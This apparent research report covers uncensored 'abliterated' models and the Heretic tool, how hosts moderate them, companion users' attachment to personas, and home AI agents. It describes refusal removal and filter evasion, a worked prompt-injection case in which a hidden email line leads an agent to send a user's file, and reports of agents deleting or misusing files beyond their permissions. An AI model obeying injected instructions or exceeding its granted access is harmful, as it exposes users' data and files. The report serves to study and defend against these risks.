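The dispute was also about honesty. The publisher had claimed on Reddit that its models drifted from the originals only about 10% as much as Heretic's did. Makers measure this drift with KL divergence, a statistic that compares the probabilities two models give to possible next words and is zero when those probabilities are identical. The accusers measured it in five models and gave each one 400 harmful requests. They also ran standard tests of ability, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

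| Publisher's model | Drift compared with Heretic's version (claim: about 10%) | Points lost on TruthfulQA (claim: none) | Refusals found (claim: none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 76% | 2.2 | 3, plus 1 with a shorter limit on answers |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54% | 3.7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 388% | 8.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 407% | 8.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 7.1 | 0 |

The claim about drift was wrong by a factor of five to forty. Hardware differences cannot explain the gap, because the accusers' measurements of Heretic's models came within 10% of the figures on those models' cards. The claim of "zero capability loss" was also false, and a Japanese tester had already reported clear losses in the 9-billion-parameter model in March. The losses do not prove that the publisher's models were worse than other abliterated models, because the accusers did not give Heretic's TruthfulQA scores for comparison.

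The claim about refusals held up best. The publisher had used a different set of requests, so a few refusals on the accusers' test do not contradict that claim. In the two cases involving Qwen3.5-4B, the model used up its space on reasoning before it reached an answer.

The publisher does not appear to have replied publicly to the accusation. The accusers say people had asked about the methods at least five times since January and never got a proper answer. One had asked for test results, a description of the method and a comparison with the original models. They say the publisher blocked people who asked too many questions. They also say the publisher ran a website for testing coding models and had called for rigorous testing of other people's work. These claims all come from the accusers, and Weidmann, whom they cite as an independent witness, is the person whose work was copied.

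The case shows that at least some makers enforce rules about credit, licences and honest claims, and will spend weeks on unpaid investigation to do it. The accusers did not object to the models answering harmful requests, and they counted refusals as defects. For example, they listed as a failure the smallest model's reply to a test request for bullying, because it offered anti-bullying material instead.

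The only real penalty the accusers could impose was damage to the publisher's reputation. Hugging Face accepts copyright complaints, but the accusers explain that Heretic's licence covers the program's code and not the models made with it, so they had no obvious grounds for getting the models removed.

In a Hacker News thread about another uncensoring tool, one member objected that its techniques seemed to be unpublished and untested, and probably left models badly damaged. Abliterlitics, the testing project behind the benchmarks in the Reaper dispute, also published *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, which compares 12 uncensored versions of a Google model with the original and uses a language model to judge all 5,200 answers to harmful requests.

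Heretic has since made honest reporting easier. A version released in May 2026 lets other people repeat a run exactly, which AutoKaam's *Heretic 1.3 Ships Reproducible Runs, Bleeds the Fork-Cloners* (2026) treats as an answer to copiers who keep their methods secret. The card for *c4ai-command-r7b-heretic-224* credits the original model and Heretic, lists the settings and describes the result as reproducible. However, Heretic generates most of such a card automatically, so the credit is weak evidence of the user's principles.

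The maker of *Qwythos-9B-v2-Heretic* also credits both, and adds that no abilities were "fine-tuned away". The method involves no fine-tuning, so this doesn't show whether the edited model got worse.

### What the hosts forbid

Hugging Face bans content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks platforms' terms. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* also lists bans on terrorist content, sexual content created without consent, and any sexual content involving minors. None of these clauses prohibits removing a model's refusals.

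Another clause could affect uncensored models more directly. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* summarises this as a duty on all users, but elsewhere labels it a rule for Australian users. Either way, the clause is hard to reconcile with running Heretic on its default settings, which target a model's refusals to requests about child abuse and terrorism. Hugging Face hosts thousands of abliterated models, so it evidently doesn't treat the clause as a ban on them.

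When community members flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face can stop short of removing it. It considers making the model less visible in feeds, asking the owner to make it private, restricting access to its files or disabling it. Anyone can propose that a page carry the label "Not For All Audiences", but the owner has to accept the change. Visitors to a labelled page see a warning that they can dismiss with one click.

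This light touch is deliberate. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face named consent as a core value and said it preferred to let users and owners settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary". This approach suits disagreements between users of the site, but it offers less to someone who appears in a fake sexual image and has never heard of Hugging Face.

GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, also assumes that people who publish security research mean well. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows such research even when it could help attackers as well as defenders. GitHub's rules for AI tools prohibit projects for making terrorist content or sexual images of people without their consent. *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* explains that staff judge a project in context, including how its owner configures it, advertises it and supports its users.

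Forums have less to moderate, since people mostly discuss models there and download them elsewhere. Reddit bans sexual content involving minors across the whole site, including r/LocalLLaMA and r/SillyTavernAI. The ban does not cover independent sites, such as the role-play website in the study by Lin and colleagues where people had reportedly shared prompts depicting child sexual abuse.

Even Hugging Face's clearest rules have not kept banned material off the site. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models made specifically to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, in violation of the company's policy. In July 2026 the research organisation AI Forensics published an audit of Spaces, the small applications that people can run on Hugging Face's website. MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content,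 report finds* (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of requests to the largest Spaces were sexual, and that the auditors found the company lacked the tools and safeguards to prevent non-consensual images.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) relied partly on a language model to classify the audit's findings, and it left out private and restricted Spaces. It covers images, so its figures do not describe language models. The figures are still relevant to enforcement because Spaces run on the company's own site, where the company has far more control than it has over a file on somebody's hard drive.

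### One model removed, others left up

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai. The version's maker had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered an abliterated GLM-5.3 under almost the same name, without the words about offensive use. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. In the maker's own tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

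The obvious explanation is that Hugging Face acts on what a maker says a model is for. This would fit its policy, which bans content "designed" for attacks, and GitHub judges projects the same way. A maker could easily get around such a rule by deleting a few words from the description and uploading the same file again. Nobody has shown that the two GLM-5.3 models were identical, but the one that remained would apparently answer most harmful requests.

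That explanation doesn't cover everything Stokel-Walker found. Another maker's version of GLM-5.3 was still online, with a card describing it as "built for offensive cybersecurity". The maker said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what somebody types). A version of a DeepSeek model with "Cybersecurity Unleashed" in its name was also online. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. It may act mainly on complaints, or its staff may not have seen the rest.

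A single removal is therefore weak evidence of a rule that makers can rely on. A maker who wants to follow the policy cannot tell from these cases whether the host forbids "offensive cybersecurity" as a purpose or accepts it as a legitimate description of the work of testing clients' defences.

A new owner may change how Hugging Face applies its rules. *'The planets aligned'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, confirmed a $12.9 billion deal to buy the company in September 2026. Stokel-Walker wrote in November that the purchase had made the handling of uncensored models an even bigger issue. It is unclear whether the sale has been completed, and neither company seems to have announced a resulting change to the content policy.

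### Would removing the models help?

Members of r/LocalLLaMA predicted that removing models from Hugging Face and GitHub would create a black market with less secure ways of sharing them. One told Lee and colleagues' forum that trusting files from those two sites was very different from trusting "a random torrent". Some politicians think such a market already exists. After seeing NCITE's demonstration in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee used the phrase "black market" for the places where people find abliterated models. WYSU points out that the main ones are Hugging Face and GitHub, both ordinary public websites.

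The members have a point about security, because a large host can scan files and disable bad ones for everybody at once, which nobody can do for torrents. But large hosts are not always safe. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hugging Face disabled five models that carried malware or tampered templates. At least two of them were advertised as uncensored, and a copy of one remained available through Ollama.

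Taking uncensored models down also does little to stop people who are willing to make their own. Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it works on a laptop costing about $400. Weidmann is preparing to keep the program available if sites such as Hugging Face take abliterated models down. Engberson, an engineer who defends Heretic, says Weidmann has already received a legal notice over it.

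Most people who use uncensored models depend on redistributors, and three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, also describes a layer of such intermediaries. If the largest redistributors stopped handling uncensored models, many users would have to learn to convert files themselves, wait for a replacement or settle for an ordinary model.

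The people who cared least would be the most likely to give up, so removal might deter a novelist annoyed by refusals but not an organised criminal. It is therefore a poor defence against the criminals Woodward mentions, who could strip the safeguards themselves. It might do more for the isolated person Hunter worries about, who may be acting on impulse and may never have planned to look for an uncensored model. Nobody knows how many people of either kind there are, so nobody can yet say whether the benefit would justify the burden on everyone else.

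As a milder alternative, Hugging Face could limit a model to people who accept conditions and leave it out of its rankings. Researchers would lose little, and casual users would be less likely to come across it. But anyone who accepts the conditions could upload an unrestricted copy, so the host would have to watch for copies too. The International AI Safety Report, which WYSU cites, suggests that hosts limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but it warns that legitimate and malicious uses are hard to tell apart once a model's weights are public.

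The effect of removing a model also depends on its size. Removing a small model achieves little when anyone with a laptop can recreate it. The maker of *GLM-5 744B Abliterated (FP8)*, by contrast, rented eight data-centre chips with 1.4 terabytes of memory between them. Even at 4.89 bits per weight, the model's 744 billion parameters take up about 455 gigabytes, far more than a normal home computer can hold. The card showed 88 downloads in a month. Few hobbyists would miss such a model, and few people could afford to make another. A host that wanted to slow the spread of the most capable uncensored models would therefore achieve the most by removing large ones.

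## What do role-play and companion users do about attachment to a persona?

People who use AI companions put much more visible effort into preserving a persona, the stable character that a model plays, than into limiting their attachment to it. Their forums have rules about what members may post, and members comfort one another, but they show little sign of agreeing on how much attachment is too much. Most of the evidence comes from users of hosted services and may not apply to local users, who have more control over a persona and fewer safeguards around it.

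### How a persona is put together

A local persona is mostly text. Before every reply, the front end joins several texts into one long document, which the model continues. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of role-play companions, contrasts this approach with fine-tuning a model to play one character. Fine-tuning portrays the character more faithfully, but it needs too much data and computing power for most users.

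| Part | What it contains | What the user changes by editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Character card | Name, personality, backstory, setting, opening message and sample dialogue, often inside a picture file | Who the character is |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as to stay in character or write long replies | How the model plays any character |
| Memory store | Facts and summaries from earlier conversations, which the front end adds when they seem relevant | What the character appears to remember |
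| Sampling settings | Numbers that control how the model picks each word | How predictable or surprising the replies are |

Writing characters is a hobby in itself. 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models' Repressed Sexuality* describes people who create erotic characters, including a cheerful talking train, and shows one character running in SillyTavern with its card. Separately, character cards from strangers can contain malicious instructions.

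A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, and on a home computer the limit is often memory. Llama 3.1 8B stores 2 × 1,024 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, which comes to 131,072 bytes per token at two bytes per number. A conversation of 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words, takes up 4.2 gigabytes on top of the 4.9 gigabytes for the quantised model. When a conversation outgrows the available space, the front end drops the oldest messages. After that, the persona's replies can draw on those messages only through what the memory store supplies.

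The model works from the written record, so an owner can change a character's past by editing that record. If a persona says something hurtful, its owner can rewrite the line, and the model will continue as though the character had said the new version. The owner can also generate several replies and keep the best, return to an earlier point and take the conversation elsewhere, or give the same card and history to a different model. Hosted services offer some of these controls, but the company chooses which ones and can replace the model at any time. A local persona lasts as long as its owner keeps the files and a computer that can run them.

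The difference matters because changes to hosted models cause a lot of distress. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, Reddit's main forum for AI companionship, which had more than 27,000 members. About 17% of the posts dealt with model updates and loss. One member wrote that their AI husband of ten months had rejected them for the first time, and they blamed a change to the model.

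A local user would face that change only by choosing it, and could delete the rejection anyway. But the same control also lets the user keep a persona from disagreeing with them for long.

### Fiction writers and people in relationships

A writer of interactive fiction may play dozens of characters and drop each one when its story ends. Someone in a relationship with a persona returns to it for months and expects it to remember them. Both may use the same program, the same model and even the same character card.

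People create a lot of fiction on Character.AI, a hosted service where users make and share characters. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) examined about 2.1 million of the greetings that introduce these characters and found that fandom, meaning stories and characters from existing fictional worlds, was central to the site. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) separates intimate role-play, which often involves a power imbalance, from narrative exploration, which relies more on fandoms and familiar plots. Some users complained that characters kept steering stories towards sex, while others shared ways around the site's filters. A local user can deal with either problem by editing the character card or changing the model.

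Users are harder to sort than characters, because many who don't come mainly for companionship still describe a chatbot as a companion. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot, as did about 53% of those who said they mainly came for entertainment. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of the chat sessions that 237 participants donated.

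These figures do not show that half of the site's fiction fans are in relationships with their characters, because a person writing a love story with a character can produce much the same transcript as a person in love with one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like exchanges can be part of a story. A better sign is what people do over time, such as whether they return to the same persona and grieve if it changes.

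Even companion forums are only partly about relationships. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight such forums on Reddit. Only 45% concerned the poster's own relationship with a bot, although the search terms favoured posts of that kind. Among 970 posts that focused on relationships, companionship and romance each accounted for about 46% and sexual content for 8%. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found sexual needs much less common than romantic ones. Romantic companionship was the main need in 23.3% of posts, and sexual or intimate connection in 3.2%.

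Makers of uncensored models advertise sex much more prominently than lasting relationships. The r/LocalLLaMA members who defended erotic role-play as a safer alternative to pornography, in the threads that Lee and colleagues read, may therefore not have been thinking of lasting relationships either. Written role-play is safer in one respect, because it involves no performers who could be exploited. But nobody seems to have compared the effects of role-play and pornography on users, so it is unclear whether role-play is safer for them too. The defence also doesn't address attachment, since a harmless sexual outlet could still become a relationship that someone finds hard to leave.

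### Does seeing the machinery weaken attachment?

Users who write a character's backstory and choose the most tender of four possible replies know that they helped create that tenderness. Knowing this might weaken their attachment, but the work might also make the persona feel more like their own.

A few members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describe times when their companion stopped seeming real. One member began to predict what the companion would say next, and words that had once been comforting started to sound hollow. Another felt that everything had little value whenever broken text reminded them that the companion had no real feelings. Small local models tend to repeat themselves and lose track of the conversation more than large hosted ones, so their users may have such moments more often.

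However, knowing that a companion is artificial does not reliably prevent distress. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as probably written by teenagers. Posters who knew they were talking to a machine still described guilt, obligation and grief. The researchers had searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress and overuse, so the study cannot show how many other people this knowledge protected.

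One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI regularly asked a companion about the code and probabilities behind its replies, and reported that hearing about the mechanics strengthened their feelings for it. This is weak evidence about local users, because asking a persona how it works is still a conversation with the character, which is very different from editing its files.

Other members treat technical adjustment as part of the relationship. One advised correcting a companion every time its style drifted, because with enough consistency "it becomes yours". Another planned to have a companion generate random numbers for its mood, health and hunger before each conversation, so its personality would vary. This would restore some of the unpredictability that people lose when they know how a persona works.

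In a 2025 thread on Google's AI developer forum, *Have you ever seen Black Mirror?*, a user described running a persona locally on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The model's restrictions upset the poster, as did its suggestions of paid services, which the poster took for advertising. When asked to review its system prompt, the model listed a requirement to defend itself against attempts to "erase sentience". The poster could read and change those instructions, but still heard sadness in the replies and called AI a primitive form of life.

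These examples show that being able to inspect and change a persona does not reliably prevent attachment. They cannot show that control deepens attachment, because the most attached people are also the most likely to spend time adjusting a persona, so the attachment may come first. An experiment could test this by giving editing controls to only some users, but nobody appears to have run one.

### Moving a companion out of ChatGPT

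OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, which many companion users preferred for its warmth, gave users of hosted models a strong reason to want more control. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it within days after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of that campaign. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are more representative of the campaigners than of GPT-4o users in general.

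The final retirement of GPT-4o came on 13 February 2026. In its announcement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said one reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. After August, only paying customers could use GPT-4o, so the figure also understates its popularity among people who had a choice.

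OpenAI did not release GPT-4o's weights, so users could not run the model on their own computers. They could keep only text, such as instructions, saved memories and old conversations. Some considered that enough. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes people who regarded a companion as separate from the model and able to move between services. One said their partner had started on GPT and now ran on Kindroid, a companion app. Others did not recognise their companion after a move. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI was grieving because their companions were "nothing like themselves" on GPT-5.

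Most of the public advice was to move to another hosted service. According to PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026), users recommended Anthropic's Claude most often. Many of the accounts discussing the retirement also linked to books, paid subscriptions or other products, so some of the people giving advice had a financial interest in it. Claude wasn't a permanent option either, because Anthropic had promised only to keep the recommended version, Opus 4.5, at least until 24 November 2026. PC Gamer mentions local models as the alternative, but warns that they need a lot of computing power and limit the length of conversations.

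*Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.8* (2026), written by a user who moved a companion to Claude, explains how to copy out the memories that ChatGPT has saved, sort them into files and paste the companion's instructions into Claude, Gemini or Grok. If the companion sounds wrong, users can add five to ten of its old replies for the new model to imitate. The guide warns that the result may be close but will never be exactly the same. As a test, it suggests switching off every memory and talking to the companion with only its basic instructions. If the replies become generic, much of what the user values is in the saved history.

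The same files would work on a home computer, but the migration guide never mentions running a model locally. Its author tried DeepSeek's hosted service, which rejected the companion's history because of "sensitive content". One of DeepSeek's open-weight models running at home would not have that filter.

The guide does not discuss dependence either. It acknowledges that the move can be emotional and draining, and tells readers to take breaks and not to expect perfection in a day. The closest it comes to discussing healthy use is a line in the companion's instructions that tells Claude the user understands the limits of AI and only wants to supplement human relationships. The author added this line after Claude repeatedly refused to play the character. It may be sincere, but it is addressed to the model and gives readers no advice.

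Some advice encourages closer attachment. After the change to GPT-5, a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI recommended keeping backups and diaries, retelling their shared history to the companion to strengthen intimacy, and inventing a small daily ritual.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people moved to local models. The largest study of the campaign, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 1,331 (2.3%) were mainly about alternatives of any kind. In another count, users asked for long-term preservation or independent use in 976 posts, a category that includes releasing the weights and running the model locally.

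Those 976 posts show what people wanted, but not that anyone had moved. Wu collected posts with a hashtag for keeping GPT-4o, so the sample would miss people who left without posting. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and had not finished checking how accurately it identified themes and demands. In the earlier sample from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 1.3% of posts, or about 20, mentioned local or open models. Local models were evidently a minor topic in these discussions, but the number of people who use them for companionship could be much larger or smaller than the number who post about it.

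### What happens when a poster seems to be in trouble?

The best-documented rule on delusion comes from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which bans discussion of whether AI is sentient or conscious. The moderators' stated reason is that such talk "tends to derail what the community is about", which concerns keeping the forum on topic rather than protecting members' mental health. The rule may still help by denying an audience to someone who claims to have awakened a conscious being, but it may also stop other members from challenging the claim.

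Despite the ban, members still write about companions as people with wishes of their own. One member was afraid of forcing a companion into romance, and another described a companion as having to choose between being Claude and being a husband. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classified 42.2% of posts as showing moderate to high anthropomorphism, with strong suspension of disbelief. Only 1.9% clearly distinguished the companion from a person.

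Other rules require warnings on sensitive material and ask members to report problems instead of confronting people. The forum admits only adults and forbids personas that depict minors. Outside designated threads, members must write at least 95% of each post themselves, which also limits how much of a companion's text they can post. The study does not record how often moderators enforce these rules.

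Members mostly offer one another acceptance. About 28.5% of posts sought validation and 18.6% offered support, while 1.9% warned about risks. Warnings may be more common than this, because the researchers could collect only top-ranked posts, and members may not vote for unwelcome posts.

About 1.7% of the posts, or roughly 26, mentioned suicidal thoughts. One person used a companion to help prevent suicide and self-harm after people they had confided in abandoned them. They asked whether this was wrong and wondered if they were looking for an echo chamber. The study analysed posts but not replies, so it does not show whether anyone responded with a crisis line, practical advice or reassurance.

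Much of the ridicule comes from outsiders. One member received a message asking whether they were insane for wanting to marry a robot, and turned it into a celebratory picture. Another found the forum through a hateful post about it elsewhere on Reddit, which did not put them off companions. Members argue that bullying isolated people only isolates them further.

There is much less evidence about forums for local models. In the Google thread, a staff member replied to the poster's distress by asking how the persona had been fine-tuned and on what data. The poster said that the concern was philosophical and that computers now had lives of their own. Staff promised to pass the feedback on, but nobody asked how the poster was. The thread is weak evidence of how hobbyists treat one another, because it was on a company's technical forum, where staff deal with faults.

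A 2026 hobbyist thread about uncensored models shows a wider range of replies, though it wasn't about companionship. One member insisted a local model was secretly scanning people's files and warned that anyone who investigated might get a visit at home. Some readers asked how that was technically possible. Another suggested the member had trusted a flattering AI to confirm a conspiracy theory. Several people downvoted the claim, but nobody asked whether the member was all right or suggested talking to someone.

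Two threads are not enough evidence of a norm, and no published account seems to describe how the moderators of r/SillyTavernAI or r/LocalLLaMA respond to a member who appears suicidal, dependent or deluded.

### What studies of companion use found

Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being overall, but people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, by 0.48 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). This second association was stronger among those who used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use it mainly for companionship. The survey measured everything at once, so using it for companionship may have made some people unhappy, or unhappy people may have been more likely to use it that way.

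Deng and colleagues built a role-play site with characters based on popular ones from Character.AI and recruited 102 experienced users. Participants talked to the characters for seven days and then stopped for seven. They reported their mood three times a day during the first week and answered a standard depression questionnaire at the start, middle and end of the study.

Participants who began with few signs of depression, loneliness or social anxiety stayed fairly stable. The three more vulnerable groups felt better during use, but their moods fluctuated more and some had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped. The study had no comparison group of similar people who never used the site, so some of the worsening could have happened anyway. It also excluded people with serious current mental-health conditions, who may be at the greatest risk.

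The posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI are more favourable. About 25.4% described a clear overall benefit and 3.0% a clear overall harm, while 12.2% mentioned reduced loneliness and 9.5% emotional dependence or addiction. These figures are shares of popular posts, not rates among users. The forum's members welcome good news about AI relationships, and someone who gave up a companion after a bad experience would have little reason to post there. A language model classified the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of a second model.

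In all three studies, someone other than the user controlled the system, so some of the problems they record would not arise with a model run at home. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described their own romantic involvement with AI. Over time, the discussion moved away from intimacy and towards platform rules, technical problems and consequences in people's lives. A local user still has technical problems, but no company can censor a partner overnight or raise the price of keeping one. In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, 2.3% of posts raised concerns about emotional manipulation by companies, but no company needs to earn revenue from a local persona.

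Privacy could make local use riskier. It is one of the main reasons people run models at home, and it may encourage them to disclose more. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, high disclosure was associated with lower well-being among companionship users. Private local companions could be worse for people than hosted ones if disclosure partly causes the lower well-being, but privacy would make little difference if unhappy people simply have more to confide.

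Deng and colleagues observed the worsening after people stopped. A local user can avoid that by never stopping, which might prevent distress or let a dependence grow unnoticed.

Local users are also a different group, because they have to choose a model, install software and often write the persona themselves. That work may discourage someone who turns to a companion in a crisis, but it would not discourage a technically confident teenager. A forum can exclude minors, but SillyTavern cannot check who is using it, and users can turn off any well-being features in a local set-up.

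Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companion services offer emotional support as well as technical tools to help people leave. No service exists to offer that help with a local persona, so the owner has to notice the problem, decide to stop and resist restoring the files from a backup.

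## How much control of their computers do hobbyists give to agents?

Unlike a persona, which can only write, an agent can act on its owner's computer. Hobbyists who discuss their agents online often give them wide access. OpenClaw, the best-known program for running an agent at home, carries out a model's commands without asking unless the owner changes the settings. Forum members regularly advise one another to set limits, but it is much less clear how many follow it.

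### How an agent acts

An agent combines a model with a harness, a program that runs tools on the model's behalf. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe the cycle:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as one that reads files.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies the details it needs.
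3. The harness runs the tool on the user's computer, sometimes after asking the user for approval.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model, which makes another tool call or gives its final answer.

An agent can take hundreds of rounds to complete a task. The model only produces text, and the harness and its settings determine what that text can do. A local harness usually runs with its user's privileges, so the agent can open, change or delete nearly anything the user can.

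The shell tool is the hardest to restrict because it runs any command the model writes. If the harness stops an agent from opening a file with its file-reading tool, the model can often print it with the shell. Zhong and colleagues found loopholes of this kind in 77 of 290 public reports about agents misusing files. Blocking dangerous commands by name doesn't work well either, because there are many ways to delete a file.

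### Prompt injection

Tool results reach the model as text in the same conversation as the user's request. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the user.

Suppose Ana's agent can read her documents folder and send email, and she asks it to summarise her new messages. One message, from a baking club she has never heard of, contains a line in white text on a white background that asks any AI assistant to email the club Ana's carrot cake recipe. When the harness fetches the message, the hidden line enters the conversation. If the model treats the line as a request, it uses the file tool to open the recipe and the email tool to send it to the club, and still gives Ana an accurate summary of her messages.

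Every tool worked as intended, and nobody broke into Ana's computer. An attacker could use the same steps to steal a tax return. The attack would fail if the agent couldn't open the folder, couldn't send email, or had to ask Ana before sending anything.

OpenClaw's maintainers warn in their security guide that prompt injection can happen even when only the owner can message the agent. They say the problem remains unsolved and call protective instructions in the system prompt "soft guidance only". In their view, firm protection has to come from the harness, through tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing.

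### What hobbyists run

OpenClaw, an AI assistant, came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 GitHub stars by August 2026, according to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its owner talks to it through an app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a program on the owner's computer, the gateway, combines each message with the chat history and the permitted tools, then sends the result to a model. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a similar assistant. Other hobbyists use coding agents such as OpenCode, which work on a folder of code and can use a local model.

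The gateway may run at home while the model runs elsewhere. One OpenClaw user quoted by Ma and colleagues found they were paying for Anthropic's Sonnet model to check every half hour whether anything was scheduled. Another planned to replace a small local Qwen model with Google's Gemma, and to switch to a hosted service if that failed too. When an agent uses a hosted model, the company that runs the model receives the text of any file the agent opens. Nobody seems to have counted how many OpenClaw users run local models instead.

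Some hobbyists have published guides to fully local set-ups. ClawBeat's *A Lobster in a Box* (2026), an AI-written summary of one such guide, describes an OpenClaw agent on a Mac with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent runs in a container, a kind of sandbox that gives a program access only to the folders its owner shares. The container has 8 gigabytes of memory. The model would need about 21 gigabytes at 4.89 bits per weight, so it evidently runs outside the container. This is reasonable because the tools, not the model, can damage files.

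Another guide, ClawBeat's *The OpenClaw Setup Nobody Talks About* (2026), adds a firewall that blocks all outgoing connections except those the owner has approved. It recommends a small computer with at least 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory and a model of 20 to 70 billion parameters. A machine with the minimum memory could run only the smaller models in that range, even when quantised.

The best evidence of what people want from these agents comes from Ma and colleagues, who used GPT-5 mini to sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from January to April 2026. In the posts about what the agent could do by itself, users tended to give it more access over time. One user who could not program wanted it to open applications and search the web. Another was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

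About 72% of the posts dealt mainly with whether the agent worked, what it could do on its own, or what it cost. The study's percentages imply that only about 10% dealt with what it could access, and fewer than half of those (44.4%) were favourable. This suggests that access is a secondary subject, which people often raise when they are unhappy with it. However, the percentages count posts rather than people, and someone whose agent never causes trouble has little reason to write about its permissions.

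### What forum members recommend

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected advice from 13 Reddit forums related to OpenClaw. They found 162 posts that described a concrete security concern and extracted 543 suggestions from the comments beneath them.

| Advice | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can reach | 27% | Give it its own GitHub account key that can only propose changes |
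| Isolate it | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only folders, or in a virtual machine |
| Monitor it | 14% | Keep a record of every action |
| Check add-ons | 12% | Write your own instead of installing a stranger's |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% | Keep real ones out of experiments |
| Keep a person in control | 10% | Approve changes before the agent makes them |
| Restrict network access | 10% | Keep the agent's controls off the public internet |

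Professionals give similar advice. According to *ASTELD* (2026), Microsoft's security team recommends, at a minimum, a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) and accounts with few privileges. It also advises against connecting OpenClaw to anyone's main work or personal accounts. OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to start with the least access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. They also suggest having a second agent, without powerful tools, read email and web pages from strangers and pass on a summary. The summary could still carry a hidden instruction, but the agent that reads the original material would be unable to act on it.

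In a Hacker News thread from early 2026, one commenter urged people to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox immediately. Another replied that people typically run the whole program inside a separate sandbox and that trusting the built-in one would be a mistake. Both assumed that an agent should not have unrestricted access to the computer.

Limiting and isolating agents is therefore a stated norm, at least among people who discuss security. It is less clear how much of the wider community shares it. The 162 posts make up about 0.6% of the more than 25,000 that were screened. Akhond and colleagues checked 200 of the posts that their software had rejected and found none that were relevant, but a sample of that size could easily miss a rate of about 1%, which would mean more than 200 overlooked posts. Even with those included, security would account for a small share of the posts.

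Spending limits and backups did not form categories of their own, although there is plenty of evidence that people need them. Of the 18 aspects of agents that Ma and colleagues examined, resource use and billing had the lowest share of favourable posts, at 35.3%. One user had set up an alert at 40,000 tokens and a routine for shortening conversations, but a simple test message still used more than 100,000. Unlike an alert, a hard limit would have stopped the spending.

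Zhong and colleagues' reports show the value of backups. Of the incidents with a known outcome, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial work to reverse, and 40% caused some permanent loss. The reports cover only failures, mostly from commercial coding tools, so they do not show how often agents destroy files. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) lists full backups among the release's main features, but how many owners make them is unknown.

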